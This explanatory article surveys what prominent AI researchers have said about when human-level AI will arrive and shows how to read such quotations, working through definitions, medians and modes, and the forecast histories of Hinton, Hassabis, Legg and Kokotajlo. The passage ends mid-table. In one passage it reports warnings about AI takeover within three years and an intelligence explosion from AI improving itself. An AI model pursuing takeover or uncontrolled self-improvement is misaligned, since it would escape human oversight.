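# Expert predictions of human-level AI: what prominent researchers have said, and how to weigh a single quotation

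## Timeline statements and the terms they use

Expert predictions of human-level AI are estimates, by people who build or study AI, of when machines will be able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have collected them for more than fifty years. In 1972, Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London, and most respondents expected a wait of fifty years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Today many of the predictions that reach the public are single remarks by well-known people in interviews, podcasts and company announcements, and writers often present one such remark as what experts think.

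A timeline statement is a public claim, explicit or implied, about when human-level AI will or will not arrive. Two from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In February, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, told *Fast Company* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was still decades away, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. In October, Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, said it was two to three years away, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

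Each remark on its own is evidence only that one prominent and well-informed person holds, or at least professes, a certain view. Neither shows how many colleagues agree, and someone who had read just one of the two would have a lopsided idea of the field. The two remarks may not even contradict each other, because people can give different dates for AGI when they have different machines in mind.

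### What counts as human-level

"Human-level AI" is the broadest of the terms. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, defines it as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. The word "approximately" leaves the threshold unclear. Suppose machines replace every hairdresser and give slightly worse haircuts at a tiny fraction of the price. If that falls short of human level, machines could put everyone out of work without ever reaching it. If it qualifies, the line is hard to draw, because buyers already prefer the output of many quite stupid machines to human work. Machine skills are also uneven, so a system at least as good as a person at every skill would, in practice, be far better at many of them. The first "human-level" machine would therefore probably look superhuman.

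Most speakers say AGI instead, but they don't share a definition of it. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes this as one of many definitions and argues that people mostly choose definitions to suit their own economic interests. Ng thinks a reasonable definition is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he objects that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify this with a much lower bar. He proposes giving a machine an ordinary computer, training it over several days for a job such as call-centre work, and testing whether it then performs as well as a skilled human.

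Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, defines it by what people can typically do. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he would give a system a very broad set of cognitive tests, then let people look for an ordinary mental task at which it still fails (Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). If they searched hard and found none, he would call it AGI for practical purposes. He has since distinguished minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from full AGI, which can also produce exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg expects three to six years between them, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, so a headline that omits "minimal" can misstate his forecast by several years.

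Others think AGI already exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day qualified as AGI. He distinguishes generality from skill. On his view the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, would require a system to learn from far less text than today's models need, and by that standard nobody has built AGI yet.

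The same ambiguity can appear in one company's statements on a single day. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company did not officially call Astra AGI, but its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

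Survey researchers have tried to define the event in words that every respondent sees. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to leave out work where being human matters in itself, such as jury service. The definition is demanding because "every task", read literally, includes plumbing and surgery. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the date for even odds was about seventy years later.

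Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and the term usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such AI could still be worse than people at many things, and a human-level system could remain in a laboratory for some time without transforming society.

A hypothetical system that does any desk job as well as a skilled professional, but costs ten times the professional's salary to run, would meet some of these definitions and fail others. It would pass Ng's test, which has no price limit. It would not be HLMI, because it costs more than the worker. It would also fail the definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which requires a system to be commercially available, to beat the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every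 mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* makes the general point that a machine that matches people at any price could plausibly come years before one that does so at a human price. The cheaper machine matters most for wages, while concerns about what a very capable machine might do apply as soon as the expensive one exists, whoever pays for it.

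A definition can also be too strict in one respect and too loose in another. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus on both counts. The question includes a robotics requirement, which could keep an otherwise very capable system from qualifying, but it doesn't require the system to carry out long projects. An AI could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

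Some of the disagreement about dates is about what the terms mean. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI is already here. Ng attributes his disagreement with Huang to definitions, according to The AI Corner, a newsletter that summarised one of Ng's interviews. Ng's standard would require a machine to learn to drive a truck through unfamiliar rainforest after tens of minutes of practice.

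Different definitions do not easily explain the gap between Ng's and Hassabis's timelines. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training one only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity by itself, which very few humans could do. His standard looks at least as high as Ng's, yet he gives a much earlier date, so the two men do seem to expect AI to progress at different speeds.

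### A forecast is a spread of probability

Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, so a careful forecaster assigns some probability to many different years. A quoted date is one number taken from that spread, and there is more than one sensible way to choose it. To keep the arithmetic short, the example here uses a hypothetical forecaster who, at the end of 2026, considers only six arrival years possible.

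| Arrival year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 30% | 30% |
| 2032 | 10% | 40% |
| 2036 | 10% | 50% |
| 2046 | 20% | 70% |
| 2056 | 20% | 90% |
| 2101 | 10% | 100% |

The modal, or most likely, year is 2029. The median year, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, is 2036. The mean weights each year by its probability. Measured as a wait from 2026, it is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 75 = 20 years, which gives 2046. The forecaster could honestly tell one reporter "most likely 2029" and another "twenty years, on average".

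The mode, median and mean differ because the distribution is lopsided. The event cannot happen in the past but could happen very late, and the late possibilities make the mean later. If the last 10% moved from 2101 to 2201, the mean would rise to 2056, while the mode and median would stay the same. If the forecaster assigned that 10% to "never", the mean would not exist, which is one good reason to compare forecasters by their medians.

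Legg gave a real example in a 2011 blog post, which Patel read back to him in the 2023 interview. The post gave AGI a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long right-hand tail) with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Both figures describe the same forecast, though a careless reader could take them for two rival predictions or a change of mind. Counted from 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean is 17. The median of a log-normal distribution is the cube root of the mode times the square of the mean, here ∛(14 × 17²), or about 16 years, so his median year was roughly 2027. In the interview he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and added "Come on, I said 50% chance" in anticipation of someone telling him in 2029 that he had been wrong.

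A median can also mislead when it is quoted without its condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption only an 80% chance of being true. The unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 was therefore about 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

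Few people have a probability in mind for every year, so survey researchers build a curve from a few points. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to them, and then averaged the curves. Their headline date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may not match any respondent's answer.

### How expert views reach the public

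Researchers sometimes volunteer their opinions publicly. Ng described his test in a New Year letter to his readers, in which he also warned that some chief executives were expecting more from AI over the next year or two than was at all likely. The speaker chooses the subject and timing of a volunteered statement, and people with nothing striking to say tend not to volunteer one.

An interviewer who raises the subject may draw a date out of a researcher who would never have published one. But interviewers often choose guests for their known views, and editors choose what goes in the headline. Legg talked to Patel for three quarters of an hour about memory, search, ethics and other topics, but the episode's title lists "2028 AGI" first and omits his 50% probability.

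A survey puts the same question to many people, including those journalists wouldn't think to call. Grace and colleagues, for example, received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains why surveys should sample opinion more evenly than voluntary statements, which are likely to come disproportionately from people with exciting things to say or strong agendas. Surveys also have weaknesses, notably their sensitivity to wording.

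A forecasting panel is a fixed group that repeatedly answers precisely worded questions, so that its organisers can score the answers as events occur. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to run for three years, with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people whom organisers select for an excellent record in past forecasting tournaments. In the spring of 2026, the institute could check whether individuals had changed their minds by comparing the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with those the same people had given nine months earlier. If it had used a new sample each time, a shift in the average might only have meant that different people had replied.

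The main collection of volunteered statements is the MIRI dataset of public predictions about human-level AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. AI Impacts later removed duplicates and added missing predictions, which brought the total from 95 entries to 65.

### Two questions behind a quotation

People use quotations about timelines to answer both what experts believe and when human-level AI will arrive, and they often switch between these two questions without noticing.

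A forecast is a good guide to expert opinion only to the extent that the speaker is typical. Legg's forecast could be the best in the world and still be a poor guide to what machine-learning researchers in general think. When the question is when human-level AI will arrive, the speaker's accuracy matters, and being typical is little sign of it. If a researcher with a long record of accurate forecasts disagreed with her colleagues, we would learn almost nothing about their views from her forecast, but it might still be the best available evidence about the date.

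A good survey can therefore measure expert opinion accurately and still predict the future badly. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research who may have no particular skill at forecasting, so the predictions are "one important piece of the puzzle" and not a reliable guide to the truth. Between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for even odds of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Both surveys may have measured opinion accurately, because opinion had shifted in a year that brought ChatGPT and GPT-4. But readers who took the 2022 date as a fact about the future would have had to revise it a year later.

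Ng's and Hassabis's remarks together show that expert opinion on when AGI will arrive ranges at least from a few years to a few decades, but not where most researchers fall within that range. The two men mean roughly the same thing by "AGI", so at least one of their predictions will be badly wrong.

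## What prominent researchers have said about dates

Other well-known researchers have given dates between Ng's and Hassabis's, and some have given dates outside that range. The table lists one statement from each of ten people, roughly in order from the earliest expected arrival to the latest. If a forecast is a number of years, it runs from the date in the second column.

| Researcher | Date said | Wording, in brief | Event meant | Probability | Original source |
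|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2026 | Possibly one to two years, possibly much longer | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | None | His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | AGI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | None | *Wall Street Journal* interview |
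| Shane Legg | December 2025 | By 2028 | Minimal AGI | 50% | Google DeepMind's podcast |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | November 2025 | About five years, if a trend continues | AI that plans its work as well as an employee | None | *Financial Times* conference panel |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | October 2024 | Several years if not a decade, perhaps much longer | Human-level AI | None | Post on X |
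| Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI | October 2025 | About a decade | AI that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person | None | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
| Geoffrey Hinton | November 2026 | Perhaps within ten years | AI smarter than people | None | Remarks in *The Telegraph* |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | November 2025 | Five to twenty years | AI that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | None | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
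| Andrew Ng | February 2026 | Decades | AI that can do any intellectual task a person can | None | *Fast Company* interview |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | November 2018 | 2200 | AGI | 50% | Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* |

Only Legg and Brooks attach a probability to their dates. The other eight don't say whether they mean a median, a most likely year or a date that wouldn't surprise them. Some of the older entries may be out of date. LeCun's is two years old, and Hassabis has changed his figure more than once in that time.

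### Hinton: from decades to about ten years

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In March 2023 he told CBS that he had until recently thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and that he now thought it might be 20 years or less. When he left Google that May, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He then wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence."

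Hinton changed his mind mostly because of how well large language models performed, according to the Chinese essayist 立平坐看云起 in *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (2026). He had assumed that such systems only did statistics on their data, which he considered very different from human understanding. But GPT-4 and similar models could reason through several steps and explain jokes. Early in 2023 he concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain, only smaller in scale.

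His later estimates did not shorten steadily as time passed. In the spring of 2025 he told CBS that AGI could arrive in ten years or less, as Fortune reported. That summer he said on the podcast *Diary of a CEO* that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, could be ten to twenty years away, according to *AI PIONEER HINTON WARNS SUPER-INTELLIGENT AI THREATENS HUMAN EXISTENCE*. In August he told an audience in Las Vegas that five to twenty years was a reasonable bet for AGI. He had given the same range in 2023, so the implied dates were now two years later. Some of the variation comes from the difference between AGI and superintelligence. The rest may just be because he has little confidence in the forecast and repeats it from memory.

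In 2026 he gave dates for more specific achievements. At a conference in New York in May, he predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He also expected AI to match Einstein within twenty years, though perhaps not in the next few.

Hinton's reason was that AI can generate its own training material. In mathematics, a system can propose conjectures, test them and learn from the failures, much as the Go program AlphaGo started by copying expert moves and came to beat experts by learning from its own games. He thinks language models can do something similar. If a model reasons from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs, it has an error to fix, and nobody has to supply new data. The argument is strongest for mathematics, where a machine can check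 a proof. In other fields, a contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong, but not which one.

Several of Hinton's remarks from the autumn of 2026 could be mistaken for predictions of when AGI will arrive. In October he told the *Guardian*, "We only have a couple of years to adapt" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). This is a deadline for society, and he didn't say what AI would exist by then. In September he and Bengio had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid series of improvements in which AI builds better AI. Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) describes that warning as a call for governments to act.

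In November, the Danish newspaper *B.T.* ran a headline in which a Nobel laureate, Hinton, warned that AI would kill us in three years, but *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) quotes no such figure from him. Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than us within ten years, and was then frightened by lectures in which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, talked about the next 18 months. A three-year figure does appear in Christiano's own lecture in Toronto, where he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). That statement is about danger, and although it implies that very capable AI could come soon, it gives no date by which Christiano thinks AGI more likely than not.

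About a week later, Hinton told Channel 4 News that AI was close to being able to develop its own next version without human help (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He did not give a year.

His largest revision therefore came in the spring of 2023. His estimate then of five to twenty years meant 2028 to 2043. In November 2026 he said "within ten years", which means by 2036. He now sounds more alarmed and has dropped the later part of the range, but his latest figure is compatible with the one he gave in 2023.

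### Hassabis: the wait gets shorter

In the usual account of Hassabis's forecasts, as told by 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he said for a long time that AGI was at least five to ten years away, shortened this to three to five years early in 2026, and told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that it was two to three years away. The pattern is less orderly once we convert these waits into calendar years and include some statements that this account omits.

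| Date said | What Hassabis said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, *Big Technology* podcast | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| March 2025, press briefing in London | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026, Davos | 50% chance by the end of the decade | By 2030 |
| June 2026, Stanford business school | Three to five years, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026, *Wall Street Journal* | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

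Between the June and October figures in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), the near end of Hassabis's range moved about eight months earlier and the far end about twenty. But the October range also lies entirely within the one he gave in January 2025. The October forecast would seem a little more precise to someone who had heard only the January interview, but a dramatic change of mind to someone who started from March 2025.

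He has said more about why he thinks AGI is possible than about why his date moved. In April 2026 he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In October he told the *Journal* that he saw difficult things ahead but no insurmountable obstacle. 澎湃新闻 links the new date partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. Success there would show that AI is useful in biology, but it would be weak evidence about a system with every human cognitive ability.

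Hassabis also thinks today's models lack the consistent reasoning and original ideas he expects from AGI, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). He regards high scores on the industry's standard tests as little more than optimisation for narrow tasks, 程 reports. So his short timeline must rest on an expectation that researchers will find the missing abilities quickly, not on a belief that current systems nearly meet his standard.

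### Bengio, LeCun and Sutskever

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton. The three researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI are closer than their tones suggest, although people often present Hinton and Bengio as worried and LeCun as dismissive.

Bengio revised his estimate much as Hinton did. In August 2023 he wrote on his blog that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, and now expected 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence". This forecast is better specified than most because it leaves an explicit 10% for dates outside the range. On a *Financial Times* panel in London in November 2025, he pointed out that the length of the tasks AI can plan and carry out had grown exponentially for about six years. If that continued, he said, AI would reach the level of an employee in about five years. He added that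 there was a lot of uncertainty and that researchers should avoid big claims. A reporter could fairly write that Bengio thinks employee-level AI by 2030 is plausible, but not that he "predicts AGI by 2030", because he was describing what would happen if the trend continued.

LeCun has long dismissed talk of imminent AGI, but his own estimates have become shorter. In December 2023 he told reporters that AI systems were decades away from anything like common sense. In March 2024 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. In October 2024 he wrote on X that it would take "several years if not a decade". He compared this with a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. LeCun calculated that this meant roughly six to nine years and concluded that he and Altman didn't disagree.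 But he added that the distribution had a long tail, because things in AI almost always take longer than people expect.

LeCun disagrees with other researchers mostly about method. He argues that language models learn from text and so never acquire the understanding of the physical world that a small child gets from looking around and handling things. He left Meta in 2025 to found a company to build systems that can predict the consequences of their actions. His timeline depends on how long that takes. On the London panel he also rejected the idea of a single arrival date, because he expects machines to overtake people in one domain after another.

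Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who now runs Safe Superintelligence, may have moved in the opposite direction. In July 2023, while still at OpenAI, he and Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". In November 2025 he told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps five to twenty years off, which means 2030 to 2045. The two date ranges barely overlap, even though the later one is for a machine that need not be superintelligent at first. But "could" can describe a small chance. Sutskever might have thought in 2023 that superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and he might still think so.

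Sutskever told Patel his reasons. Models do extremely well on difficult tests and then make elementary mistakes in ordinary use. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for ten thousand hours and excels at it, but has less general talent than one who practised for a hundred. He thinks people generalise far better than models do, and from far less experience. In his view, making models bigger will not close that gap, so the field needs new ideas, and nobody can predict with much precision when those will come.

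### Ng and Brooks: the long timelines

Writers still quote a comparison that Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made at an Nvidia conference in March 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. *The Register* put the line in its headline. Ng granted that killer robots might exist in the far future, and that people might one day colonise Mars and overcrowd it, but he argued that nobody could do useful work on either problem yet. The remark, now more than eleven years old, implies that he thought dangerous AI was a long way off, but it gives no date for human-level AI.

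Ng has since been more direct. In a 2023 talk at Stanford, he said AGI was decades away, perhaps 30 to 50 years, and that he hoped to see it in his lifetime. In February 2026 he again said "decades" to *Fast Company* but gave no numbers, so we can't tell whether he has revised his estimate. Two decades from 2026 would be 2046, which is earlier than his 2023 range, while four decades would fall within it. In a September 2026 interview with Bloomberg, he discussed the risk of human extinction but gave no date for AGI. A low estimate of that risk doesn't imply a late date, since a person can expect powerful machines soon and think them safe.

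In November 2025 Ng told NBC News that training AI models involved so much complicated manual work that the current approach would not lead to AGI by itself. Engineers have to choose the data and prepare the model for one kind of task after another, whereas a person can learn a new job without a team of specialists. Anyone who expects AI to take over the engineers' work can dispute this reason. Amodei argued in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up the development of its next models, and Hinton now thinks the process could soon run without people. If they are right, the manual work Ng describes is temporary. They would still need to answer his other objection, that machines learn new skills much more slowly than people do.

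Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, expects the longest wait of the ten. Martin Ford asked the people he interviewed for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Only two let him publish their answers under their names, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and Brooks, who said 2200. The average of all 18 answers was 2099.

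At the start of that year Brooks had also published a list of dated predictions on his blog, which he has reviewed every January since. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would appear in 2048, and that one that understands people the way a six-year-old does would not appear before 2050. In a 2017 essay on mistakes in AI prediction, he argued that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it has the general competence a human would need to do it. He also thinks they underestimate how long it takes to turn a demonstration into something that works reliably in the world.

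### How far apart they are, and why

The ten statements range from 2027, the earliest date Amodei considers possible, to 2200, Brooks's date for even odds, and Brooks accounts for most of that spread. Short timelines are no longer limited to a few enthusiasts. Eight of the ten people gave a date, or a range that begins, within about ten years of when they spoke, and only Ng and Brooks fall clearly outside that window.

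Most of the clear revisions have been towards earlier dates. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio both cut decades from their estimates within months of seeing what the new language models could do. LeCun and Hassabis made smaller changes later. Sutskever may have moved to a later date, and Ng and Brooks have not clearly changed their estimates. The direction of a revision is easier to establish than its size, because a forecast given as a number of years has to be counted from when it was made. Someone who says "ten years" in 2023 and again in 2026 has moved the predicted date three years later without appearing to change position.

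Some of the apparent disagreement arises because researchers are predicting different events. Brooks's predictions concern robots, which have to climb stairs and open doors, while a system could meet Amodei's description of powerful AI without a body. Karpathy's definition originally covered all economically valuable work. He told Patel that people in the field had quietly dropped physical work, which left perhaps 10 to 20% of the economy.

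Ng and Sutskever may disagree less than Ng and Hassabis do, even though Ng is known as a sceptic and Sutskever founded a company to build superintelligence. For both, the ability that matters is learning a new job as quickly as a person does. The upper end of Sutskever's range is twenty years, which is the least that Ng's "decades" could mean.

Other differences come from guesses about how soon someone will make a discovery, and have little to do with definitions. Hassabis, LeCun and Sutskever all think that today's systems lack some important ability. Hassabis expects researchers to supply it by 2029. LeCun thinks it could take a decade or more, and Sutskever up to twenty years.

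## Reading one quotation: its source, event, date and probability

Readers usually get a predicted date for human-level AI third-hand. The speaker answers a question, a reporter shortens the answer, and another writer copies the reporter. Recovering the original forecast takes six steps. Their order matters because the probability behind a quotation is worth working out only if the speaker said the words quoted.

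1. Find the original recording, transcript, post or paper. If the trail ends at a news story, treat the words as a reporter's account of what the person said.
2. Read the question as well as the answer, and carry on past the quotable part. Guests often accept an interviewer's definition for the sake of conversation and qualify their answer a moment later.
3. Fix the date on which the person spoke, then turn any wait into calendar years. Old remarks come back. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of machine reasoning, argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. The comment circulated widely again in October 2026, according to Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026). It describes a delay with no stated starting point, so no amount of care will turn it into an arrival date.
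4. Name the event in the speaker's own terms. "AGI" is rarely enough.
5. Recover the probability. The date may be a median, a mode, a mean or the edge of a range. If the speaker gave no probability, leave it blank. Anyone who assumes that "by 2030" means a 50% chance has invented a forecast.
6. Note what the quotation left out, especially the conditions, the range around the date and the speaker's own doubts.

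### Shane Legg's forecast, 2009 to 2026

Legg has left an unusually full record of his predictions. The press reports his estimate as a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is accurate but incomplete. Comparing that figure with his earlier statements causes problems.

At the end of 2009, Legg wrote on his blog that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025 (*Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, 2009). After trying to set out his beliefs more systematically, he still put the mode at about 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He explained that the mean was later because of the probability he gave to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic.

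On the last day of 2011, Legg kept the same mode and mean, assuming nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. This is the log-normal forecast with a median of roughly 2027. To calculate the probability for any particular period, we also need the forecast's spread. If we count from the beginning of 2012, the day after he posted, his mode is 13 years away and his mean is 16.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The median wait, *m*, and a measure of spread, σ, determine the distribution. The mode is *m* × e^(−σ²) and the mean is *m* × e^(σ²/2). Dividing the mean by the mode removes *m* and leaves e^(1.5σ²). Here the ratio is 16/13, or 1.231, and its natural logarithm is 0.208, so σ² is 0.138 and σ is 0.372. The median wait is 16 divided by e^(0.069), or 14.9 years, which ends very nearly at the start of 2027.

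To find the chance of arrival within *t* years, we divide ln(*t*/*m*) by σ and look up the result in a table of the normal distribution. "By 2028" could mean before 2028 starts or before it ends. For the 16 years before 2028, the result is 0.186, or a 57% chance. For the 17 years to the end of 2028, it is 0.349, or 64%.

Legg's 50% is higher than his 2011 curve implies once we account for the years that have passed without AGI, even though the curve originally gave about 60%. Of 1,000 possible futures drawn from that curve, 431 have AGI by the end of 2025, so we can rule those out. Of the remaining 569, 205 have AGI arriving in 2026, 2027 or 2028. Someone who had kept the 2011 curve, and had learned nothing since except that AGI had not arrived, should therefore have given a 36% chance at the end of 2025.

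The same calculation works for any date on which he spoke.

| Seen from | Share of the 2011 curve already past | Chance before 2028 | Chance by end of 2028 | Median, given no arrival yet | Legg's figure at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 0% | 57% | 64% | End of 2026 | The curve itself |
| End of 2023 | 28% | 41% | 50% | Start of 2029 | 50% by 2028 |
| End of 2025 | 43% | 25% | 36% | Mid-2030 | 50% by 2028 |
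| Late November 2026 | 50% | 15% | 28% | Early 2031 | 65% before 2028 |

In 2023, Legg told Patel that he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, which matched his old curve if "by 2028" included the year itself. By December 2025, the old curve's median had moved to mid-2030, so repeating the 2028 forecast meant expecting AGI about two years earlier than the curve implied. A forecaster who repeats a date as the years pass has changed their mind, whether or not they mention it. In late November 2026, the old curve implied a 15% chance of arrival before 2028, while Legg's own figure was 65%.

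The percentages are rough, mainly because they depend on the shape of the curve. Taking "2025" and "2028" as the middle of each year instead of the start only moves the 36% to 35%. But in a written question-and-answer exchange, also in 2011, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His log-normal curve gives only 2% by the end of 2018 and reaches 90% by 2036, so the two forecasts have similar medians but very different tails. A log-normal curve fitted to the question-and-answer figures gives about 19% by the end of 2028, as seen from the end of 2025, which is even further below the 50% he gave at the time.

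A bigger difficulty is that the event has changed. Legg's early posts were about "human level" AGI, a term he called rather vague in 2011, but the 50% he gave in December 2025 was for minimal AGI, as The Decoder reported. If he originally meant something like minimal AGI, his timeline has shortened. If he meant something closer to full AGI, which he now expects three to six years after minimal AGI, his current date for the same event is roughly 2031 to 2034, a little later than the old curve implies. The early posts are worded too loosely to determine which he meant.

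### An early tail treated as the forecast

In Boys Who Cried AI, an online record of failed AI predictions, the entry *Shane Legg* lists 2018 as his predicted date for human-level AI. It marks the prediction as incorrect because the early tail he had thought plausible passed without human-level AI, even though it also notes that he gave a distribution and not a single date.

The entry also attributes to Legg a sentence that isn't in its cited source, the 2011 question-and-answer exchange. In that sentence, he expects human-level AI in the mid-2020s and puts "significant mass on the years around 2018". In the exchange, Legg named three years, and 2018 was the year by which he put the probability at 10%.

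Someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen. A common way to score such forecasts, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Legg's 10% scores 0.01 because the event didn't happen, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Boys Who Cried AI has counted this forecast as a failure, though it was one of his better ones. One good score doesn't prove much, since we would need many of his 10% forecasts to see whether about a tenth of them came true.

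Legg's 2011 curve gave human-level AI only a 43% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, so it was slightly more likely than not to miss that date. That year has also passed, and a critic could make more of this because it was the year he considered most likely.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the year 2034

Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now forecasts AI with the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might develop. On 12 October 2026, Voss reported that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median estimate for AGI from 2027 to 2034, but very little of that claim holds up when checked.

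The year 2034 refers to a different event, superintelligence. Voss says so further down the same article, and gives the early 2030s for AI that can write software autonomously. An earlier report by TechCentral.ie described the revision in the same way. When the story first circulated in January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* also opened with a delay to autonomous coding, which Kokotajlo sees as a step towards superintelligence.

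In a note they added to the foreword that November, Kokotajlo and his colleagues explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year when they published. Their medians were somewhat later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028.

The 2034 figure may not have been Kokotajlo's. After the January stories, AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group's website had by default displayed a forecast based on the assumptions of his colleague Eli Lifland, who expects a longer wait, and several newspapers had taken this for Kokotajlo's view. The displayed date also came from a single run of the model with every input set to its median. That can differ a good deal from the median date, which is the middle result of many runs with varying inputs.

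Kokotajlo's actual median for AGI in January 2026 was December 2030, about two and a half years later than his median when he published the scenario. Voss's figures imply a shift of seven years. The group's record of Kokotajlo's earlier medians goes back to 2018.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
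| Early 2020 | 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
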